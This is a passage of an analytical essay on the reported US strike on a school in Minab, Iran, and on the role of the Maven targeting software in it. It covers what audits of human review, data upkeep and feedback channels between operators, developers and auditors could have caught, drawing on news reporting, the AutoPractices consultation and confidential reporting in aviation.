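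Bloomberg's sources also described a shortage of people and time. The Pentagon had cut about 90 per cent of its civilian-harm staff, who help commanders foresee and avoid civilian deaths, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Staff preparing the first day's 1,000 or more strikes used Maven, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

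The newsletter's headline overstates its evidence, because the officials it cites named AI as one cause among several. Bloomberg's account also depends on officials who chose what to reveal, though other reporting gives it some support. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, described the cuts two months earlier and reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

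CNN's reporting in July put more of the blame on commanders. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites three sources who said that senior officers had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the warnings were inside the platform that staff use to develop targets.

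The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. If the platform displayed warnings about old entries, it is unclear why staff were waiting for Maven to flag the problem. The warnings and Maven's target lists may have been on different screens, seen by different people. Or the warnings may have been so common that nobody took one as a sign of a problem with a particular building. Investigators would need the logs to determine what happened.

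The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. The first two, completed within a week, indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and they called the omission unprecedented. Central Command had also restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

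A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent inquiry by people outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official said the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources suspected damage control instead. They pointed out that the intelligence agency's director had lost his job after its assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president. In either case, an inquiry that submits its report to the command under investigation depends on that command to release it.

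### The dispute over AI's role

Officials have given quite different accounts of AI's role. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on a common human mistake in war. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

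Nearly all of these statements can be true. No public evidence suggests that AI invented the military label, since it was already in the agency's database. But software could have turned the old database entry into a recommendation that looked new, and people could have examined it less closely because they assumed the software had checked it. Palantir's answer addresses where the error came from but not how its product affected the people using it.

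David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Cooper has described the same division of labour for the whole campaign. But a person also makes the final decision when human control is only nominal, so an auditor cannot infer from this what the person saw or checked.

The full report might not resolve the matter either. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. If nobody recorded which entries on the Minab list came from Maven's suggestions, investigators would have to rely on what people remembered weeks later, when they already knew what had happened.

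### Outside inquiries and Congress

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. The mission could examine the site, the victims and the weapon, but not the target file. Its report can therefore support a legal conclusion about the attack, but it leaves open whether a particular reviewer had the time or information to stop it.

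Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Evidence about reviewers would help show which precautions were feasible. Skipping recent images is hard to excuse if they were available and took two minutes to open, but if the person who approved the strike had no access to them, the failure was at a higher level.

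On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission cannot pass bills, and without the people who ran the campaign, the hearing was unlikely to add much evidence about Minab.

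About two dozen Democratic senators had demanded an unclassified account in July. President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October.

### Which failures an audit could have found

Going through the reported failures with an auditor's methods in mind gives mixed results. The table assumes that the officials' accounts are accurate.

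| Reported failure | Where it lay | What an audit could have found beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as military | Data upkeep | The share of old entries that were wrong, though probably not this one |
| A 2019 correction never reached the main database | Data upkeep | The missing connection, by following a trial correction |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Human involvement | The mistaken belief, with a prediction test or seeded file |
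| Commanders bypassed warnings | Command decisions | The habit, if it had appeared in exercises |
| Hours of target work shrank to minutes | Command decisions | The effect on reviewers, by testing them at that pace |
| The civilian-harm team fell from ten to one | Staffing | The cut was no secret, but its effect could have been measured |

The case for auditing human involvement is strongest for the staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. An examiner could have asked them whether the software would raise an alert about a site that nobody had checked for ten years, and then shown them what it did. A stronger test would have been a file with a planted error, such as a clinic that an old entry listed as a barracks, with a recent image one click away. If 8 out of 10 analysts had approved the file without opening the image, Central Command would have learned in an exercise that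 each part of the process was relying on another to do the check.

The old database entry is a different kind of problem, because even an attentive reviewer might have had no better information to check. Inspectors could have compared a random sample of entries with new satellite images. If 2 per cent of entries were wrong, a sample of 150 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong entry. But if the list had 1,000 entries, the sample would have had only a 15 per cent chance of including the school. The inspectors could have warned that about 20 entries were probably wrong without knowing which ones. The right response would have been to recheck the whole list, starting with the oldest entries and those closest to homes.

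The analyst's note from 2019 is more frustrating because someone had already found the error. Inspectors could have entered a harmless trial correction in the analysts' tool and looked for it in the target database a week later. This would have tested the connection between the two systems more than anyone's judgement, so an audit limited to the officers who approve targets would have missed the problem.

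The usual worry about automation bias is that people defer too readily to machines. If CNN's sources are right, these commanders instead overrode a system's warnings to check. An auditor who counted every override as a sign of independent judgement would have rated them well.

Judging the commanders fairly also requires knowing how many targets carried a warning. If 50 of 1,000 did, ignoring the warnings would be reckless, because rechecking those targets at half an hour each would take only 25 hours. If 800 did, the warning did little to single out the school, and rechecking them all would take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts. Investigators looking at one mistaken strike would find a bypassed warning in both cases. With 800 warnings, though, the main failure would be letting the target list become outdated over years and then ordering a large attack at a few days' notice.

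Testing reviewers at the planned pace might have shown commanders the consequences of that order. The Pentagon had good reason to expect a fast opening to such a war, and exercises with Maven had already aimed at 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. A test seeded with mislabelled sites and run at that speed could have measured how many of them reviewers approved. Commanders might still have accepted the risk, since an audit leaves that decision to them, but it would have been harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew about it.

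The staff cuts were known without an audit. All the top commanders whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian-harm programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). An audit could have supported their objection with numbers. If a civilian-harm specialist spends six minutes on each file, 1,000 files take 100 hours, which is ten hours each for a team of ten, or more than four days without sleep for one person. Nobody can be sure that a full team would have noticed the school, but it would have had time to look. By August the department was considering a partial restoration of the programme.

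To reduce the influence of hindsight on all these judgements, investigators could place the original Minab file among 30 similar ones, give them to analysts from another command who did not recognise the site, and count how many analysts picked out the school. If most did so within a few minutes, anyone who looked could easily have caught the error. If few did, it would be wrong to blame the original reviewers. To deal with the selection problem, investigators could also draw 50 targets at random from the same day and check how many involved old images or bypassed warnings. If 40 of them showed the same shortcuts, that would mean the Minab decision was made in the usual way but had an exceptionally bad outcome.

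### Checking intelligence with more AI

Central Command has responded partly by expanding its use of AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, reports that the command made dozens of changes to the software with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The command has also added open sources, such as public information about activity near a target, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone approves a strike.

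The new functions suggest that the old version of Maven lacked a check that users would have found valuable. They also fit the reported causes fairly well, since a comparison with public maps might have revealed the school. Erfan treats them as a tacit admission that Maven was at fault, but that does not follow, because a company may add a safeguard after an accident even if its absence did not cause the accident.

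Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one target list, the old label stays in the source database, where the next list or an ally's software could still use it. Someone has to correct the original entry and confirm that the correction arrived.

The new checks could also recreate the misplaced reliance that the officials described. Suppose that 100 entries are wrong and analysts working alone find 40, so 60 get through. If Maven flags 80 of the wrong entries and the analysts stop checking the rest, 20 get through. In a region with poor imagery, however, Maven might flag only 30, and 70 would get through, more than without the tool. If the analysts kept checking unflagged entries as well as they did before, 12 would get through in the first case and 42 in the second.

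Users can therefore safely rely on an absence of flags only where someone has measured how many errors the tool misses, and Central Command has published no such figure. Dozens of changes to the software should also trigger a new test of its users. Analysts at Central Command would probably recognise the Minab file, which would otherwise be a natural choice for a seeded case, so the examiners will need to use an unfamiliar school.

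## How reports from operators and developers reach an audit

An analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the main target database. Auditors depend on such observations because people who use a system every day find errors that no examiner thought to test for. A feedback channel is an established way for operators, commanders, testers and developers to report errors, doubts, changes and corrections. The 2024 recommendation called for audits "via robust communication channels" but did not describe any. Its three authors later worked on a consultation that supplies some of the detail.

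### The AutoPractices consultation

The AutoPractices Project gathered its material between October 2024 and June 2025. The team invited people it considered knowledgeable about military AI, including lawyers, engineers, academics, campaigners, and serving and former military personnel. It gave them an online survey of eight optional, open questions, most of which asked for their top three concerns or activities. The researchers also held interviews without a fixed list of questions. They sorted the answers into eight themes, which were set out in an interim report (Nadibaidze, 2025, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*). Two workshops followed, one online and one in Odense, Denmark. The team also invited the 21 participants to comment on the draft of the final toolkit, which contains 54 sets of practices.

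One workshop exercise involved a swarm of underwater drones that encounters an object it cannot identify. In the first version, an operator who recognises the object as harmless can change the swarm's software immediately, and the drones never flag it again. In the second, the operator can only log the object, and testers must check the change before it takes effect. The first version is faster, but one tired operator's mistake would spread to every drone, and the error rate measured in tests would no longer apply. The toolkit is closer to the second version because it recommends reviewing feedback before using it to update a system.

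While a system is in service, users should keep sending their observations to its testers and developers. Units should log the targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems. They should also collect data on malfunctions, as an airliner's "black box" does, including how the people involved saw what happened. In addition to the independent audits and retests mentioned earlier, the project advises governments buying a system to run their own tests, even if the vendor or an ally has already tested it. It adds that documentation alone does not reduce risk, and that lessons from one context may not apply in another.

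The consultation is good evidence of which safeguards knowledgeable people consider important, but weak evidence that any of them works. The team chose whom to invite, and participation was voluntary. The survey gave everyone the same definition of human agency and asked how to ensure it, which left little room for someone who would trade some agency for speed. The project does not report how many participants backed each practice. It also gives no breakdown by profession because participants might not have accepted the team's categories, Nadibaidze explains. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 49 participants had ever used a targeting system.

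Some participants, such as Arthur Holland Michel and Nathan Wood, had already published on these systems, so agreement between the toolkit and their work is not independent confirmation. The same applies to a statement that Bode (2026), who led the project, made at UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Drawing on the project, she recommended consistent documentation that carries knowledge and concerns along the chain of command, and "feedback, communication and contestation mechanisms" that connect the people who use a system with those who worked on it earlier.

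A contestation mechanism lets users challenge an output, for example by checking it against other intelligence. Unlike a comment box, it must let them delay the decision while someone investigates the objection. Bode said its effect would ultimately depend on an organisational culture open to feedback.

### Four channels and what each can answer

Reports from operators to developers help an auditor find out whether the system fails in ways the tests missed. Suppose most analysts expect a field on the display to show the date of the image, but it shows the time when an analyst opened the file. Every label could be correct, so a test of the model would find nothing wrong, yet analysts would keep mistaking old images for new ones. To reproduce the problem, the developer needs the software version, the input and the settings as well as the analyst's complaint.

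Developers have to tell operators about changes to the system and about its known limits. An auditor can use these notices to check whether operators had the information they needed to foresee errors, but also needs to check whether operators understood them. If 20 analysts received an email about an update and only 6 can say what it changed, the other 14 are still working from what they knew about the old version.

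Operators also pass doubts and refusals to commanders, and records of these help show whether an operator's judgement could affect the outcome. The auditor needs to see each objection, the commander's answer and what happened to the target. If analysts recorded 30 doubts in a quarter and all 30 strikes went ahead on time without another look at the evidence, the doubts had no influence. If no doubts were recorded, that would also need explaining.

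Finally, the unit gives its logs and incident reports to an independent auditor, who can use them to test whether the unit's account is true. The auditor should choose which files to read, since a unit asked for ten examples will naturally send good ones. The auditor can also compare the logs with the incident reports to find missing reports. If the log contains 15 rejections marked "wrong building" and the developer received only two reports of wrong buildings, the unit may not have passed on the other 13.

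### One report from discovery to reply

In a hypothetical case, an analyst reviews a recommendation to strike a building labelled "barracks", opens a recent image and sees ambulances outside what is now a clinic. The label dates from 2017. The analyst rejects the recommendation and files a report. The unit's officer for responsible AI triages the report, assessing how urgent it is, and blocks the outdated entry so that nobody else can use it for a strike.

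Testers load the same entry and get the same result. They find that the software displays old labels without their dates. They also find 40 more entries from the same source, six of which have wrong labels. Database staff correct those six labels and the original one, and the developer adds the date to the display. Examiners test whether analysts notice outdated labels with the new display, and the officer tells the analyst what the report led to.

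| Step | Record it leaves | Delay to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst files a report | Entry number, image, software version, reason for rejection | 20 minutes after discovery |
| Officer triages it and blocks the entry | Urgency rating, time of the block | 2 hours after the report |
| Testers reproduce the fault | Inputs, settings, results | 2 days |
| Staff correct the data | Old and new labels, approver, confirmation from every copy | 3 days |
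| Examiners retest users | Share of outdated labels caught | 8 days |
| Officer replies to the analyst | The reply and the analyst's response | 1 day |

The whole process takes two weeks, but the most dangerous delay is the first two hours and twenty minutes, when another headquarters could still have attacked the clinic using the same entry. Without the block, the danger would have lasted about five days, until the entry was corrected. An auditor should therefore report the time taken to block an entry separately from the time taken to correct it.

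Replying to the analyst who filed the report also helps check the repair. The analyst might answer that the clinic has a second entry, under another name, that nobody has changed. An analyst who never hears back has less reason to file another report.

Average delays can hide the worst cases. Suppose a unit has received 100 reports, closed 80 in a median of five days and left 20 open for more than three months. If it counts only closed reports, it will give its median delay as five days. The auditor should list open reports by age and read the oldest in full, because they may describe problems that nobody knew how to fix.

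### Who receives and translates reports

The triage officer in this case is based on a proposal in CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, published in April 2025. The proposed responsible-AI officers would document faults and mistakes, advise operators, and pass on new research. CSET wants the incident reports to go into a central repository that operators and researchers can search. A unit in Europe could then learn that one in the Pacific had seen the same fault a month earlier.

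The proposal also includes routine logging of how people use a system and how well it works, with commanders sharing the data with test experts and data scientists. This would help with problems that go unreported because nobody has noticed them. CSET argues by analogy with existing safety programmes and does not present a trial. The analogy is reasonable, though a wrong label may be harder to notice than a vehicle accident.

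Britain's senior officers for responsible AI each oversee a whole defence organisation, so somebody else would have to read the analyst's form that morning. All 18 were in post by September 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), which described them as "in the foothills of this journey". Burges Salmon notes that the ministry does not expect its suppliers to appoint such an officer. A unit's contract should therefore name the person at the supplier who must answer the unit's reports.

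Triage also needs staff. If 500 analysts each filed one report a week and each report took 20 minutes, triage would take 167 hours a week, or more than four full-time posts. The Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers findings by Congress's audit agency. An office that small could not do the triage for a large force on top of its own work, so units would have to do most of it.

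Someone must also turn an analyst's complaint into something a developer can act on. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue that policy and research neglect the people who do this, whom they call integrators. These are the project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface experts who fit a system into an organisation and connect its developers with its users. Developers often know little about military work, and senior officers seldom understand the technical details of AI. Müller and colleagues observe that integrators go unnoticed when they do their job well.

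Users can have much more institutional power than integrators, which makes it hard for integrators to speak up and can lead to what the paper calls "employee silence". A powerful user may overrule an integrator or dismiss one hired as an outside consultant. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, where the users include ministers and generals, so the imbalance is probably smaller in a targeting cell. It relies on historical examples and a hypothetical language model, and does not survey integrators. An auditor could still easily act on its argument by interviewing integrators apart from their superiors and asking which warnings or requests for changes others had turned down.

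### Confidential reporting in aviation

Civil aviation has long asked people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn pilots at other airlines.

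The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, then concluded that it would work better if a neutral body received the reports. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over that role in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it a report of anything unsafe. Its analysts may call the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They also report urgent hazards to the regulator and others who can fix them.

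Reporters also receive some protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the regulator will generally waive the penalty, provided the pilot has no recent violations. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The waiver gives people a reason to report a near miss, which a flight recorder would capture only as an ordinary landing.

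A military reporting system could protect an analyst who approved a clinic as a target and realised the mistake before the strike. It could not promise the same protection after an unlawful attack, because armed forces must investigate possible war crimes. The system's designers would have to explain this limit in advance, because an analyst who discovered it only after filing a report would probably warn colleagues not to file theirs.

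Confidentiality is also harder to maintain in a headquarters than across a national airline industry. If six analysts work on a target list and only one was on duty on a given night, removing the name from a report about that night does little to hide who wrote it. Combining reports from many units before sharing them would protect reporters better. Reports that need action within hours cannot wait to be combined, so the people who file them need protection from reprisal more than anonymity.

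### Secrecy, rank and suppliers' logs

A useful report about a wrong label contains the image, the location and often the type of sensor, all of which may be secret. The supplier's engineers may not be cleared to see them. The unit can keep the full report for cleared testers and send the supplier a shorter one, such as "the current version displays labels without their dates". The shorter report is enough for the engineers to start work on the display, but not to find out why a model mistook a particular tractor for a tank.

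CSET urges military leaders to publish at least some incident reports, even if their instinct is to classify everything. Publication could prevent similar harm in other armed forces or in civilian life. It could also help another government recognise a malfunction that it might otherwise mistake for aggression. But enemies could learn from the reports which decoys work, so a force should fix a weakness before publishing a report about it.

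A superior can block a report at any level of command. The officer in CSET's proposal serves in the same unit as the commander whose operation a report might delay. One remedy is for the software to copy each report to the central repository when the analyst files it. The commander could then add an explanation but not suppress the report.

Collecting more data on users might make them less honest if they think their superiors will use it against them. One respondent quoted by Nadibaidze wanted an organisation where people could report mistakes "without restraint". Another, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, supported keeping records but warned against extensive surveillance. A unit could share individual review times only with auditors and the analysts themselves, and give commanders the figures for the whole team. Commanders would then find it harder to single out a careless reviewer,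 although auditors still could.

Suppliers control some of the most important evidence. A company that holds the logs on its servers may decide how long to keep them and which fields an auditor can read. Contracts can address this, and one AutoPractices respondent suggested clauses that let users request changes at no extra cost if drift weakens human control. An auditor would also need rights to export the logs in a readable format, keep them for several years and receive notice of every model change. The AutoPractices Project recommends maintaining a range of suppliers where resources allow, since a force that can switch suppliers is better able to insist on such terms.

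Legislation could strengthen reports from operators and developers. A bipartisan US Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, October 2026). Such requirements would help an audit of human involvement if they covered user logs and known faults, but much less if they covered only the model's performance.

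A unit can also record what it sends to a model and what comes back. Müller and colleagues recommend this for ready-made language models, which in their view come with practically no documentation. They also recommend monitoring for updates to the underlying model. A log of inputs and outputs would show when the answers changed, but the supplier would still have to explain why.

Users can also avoid the logs altogether. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users may turn to a freely available system if the official one is too restrictive. They point to the American officials who used the messaging app Signal to discuss an attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. An auditor should therefore ask staff which other tools they use, and treat the answers as a sign of what the official system lacks.

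### When few reports come in

A low number of reports may mean that a system makes few errors, or that people miss the errors or do not report them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In many of the other cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Analysts could likewise leave a wrong label unreported if they regard correcting it as an ordinary part of the job.

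Suppose two units each file four reports in a month:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 5 | 100 |
| Errors that analysts catch | 4 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Caught errors that they report | 4 (100%) | 4 (20%) |

Each unit filed four reports, so the reports alone can't distinguish them. An exercise with planted errors can, as long as it includes the usual reporting form and examiners count reports as well as rejections. If examiners planted 200 errors in each unit's files, Unit A would report about 160 (80 per cent) and Unit B about 8 (4 per cent). Dividing each unit's four real reports by its percentage gives an estimate of 5 actual errors in Unit A and 100 in Unit B.

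Four reports are too few for a precise estimate in Unit B. Even if the exercise exactly measured the shares of errors that analysts report, the true number of errors there could plausibly be from about 30 to 250, compared with 4 to 8 in Unit A. The estimate also assumes that analysts report errors as often in routine work as in the exercise. If they report less often when nobody is testing them, the true number is higher than estimated.

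The exercise also helps locate the fault. Unit B's analysts miss most errors, so they need more time, better information or practice. They also don't report most of the errors they catch, perhaps because the form takes 15 minutes or because the last person to use it got into trouble. The auditor can check what happens after filing by sending a harmless trial report through the system and seeing whether it reaches the developer and whether anyone replies.

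If Unit B shortened the form and its analysts began to report every error they caught, the monthly count of reports would rise from 4 to 20 with no change in the software. A commander who judged the unit by its number of incidents would think the problem had grown fivefold. So nobody should set a target for reducing reports, and the auditor should publish the count only alongside the results of the latest exercise.
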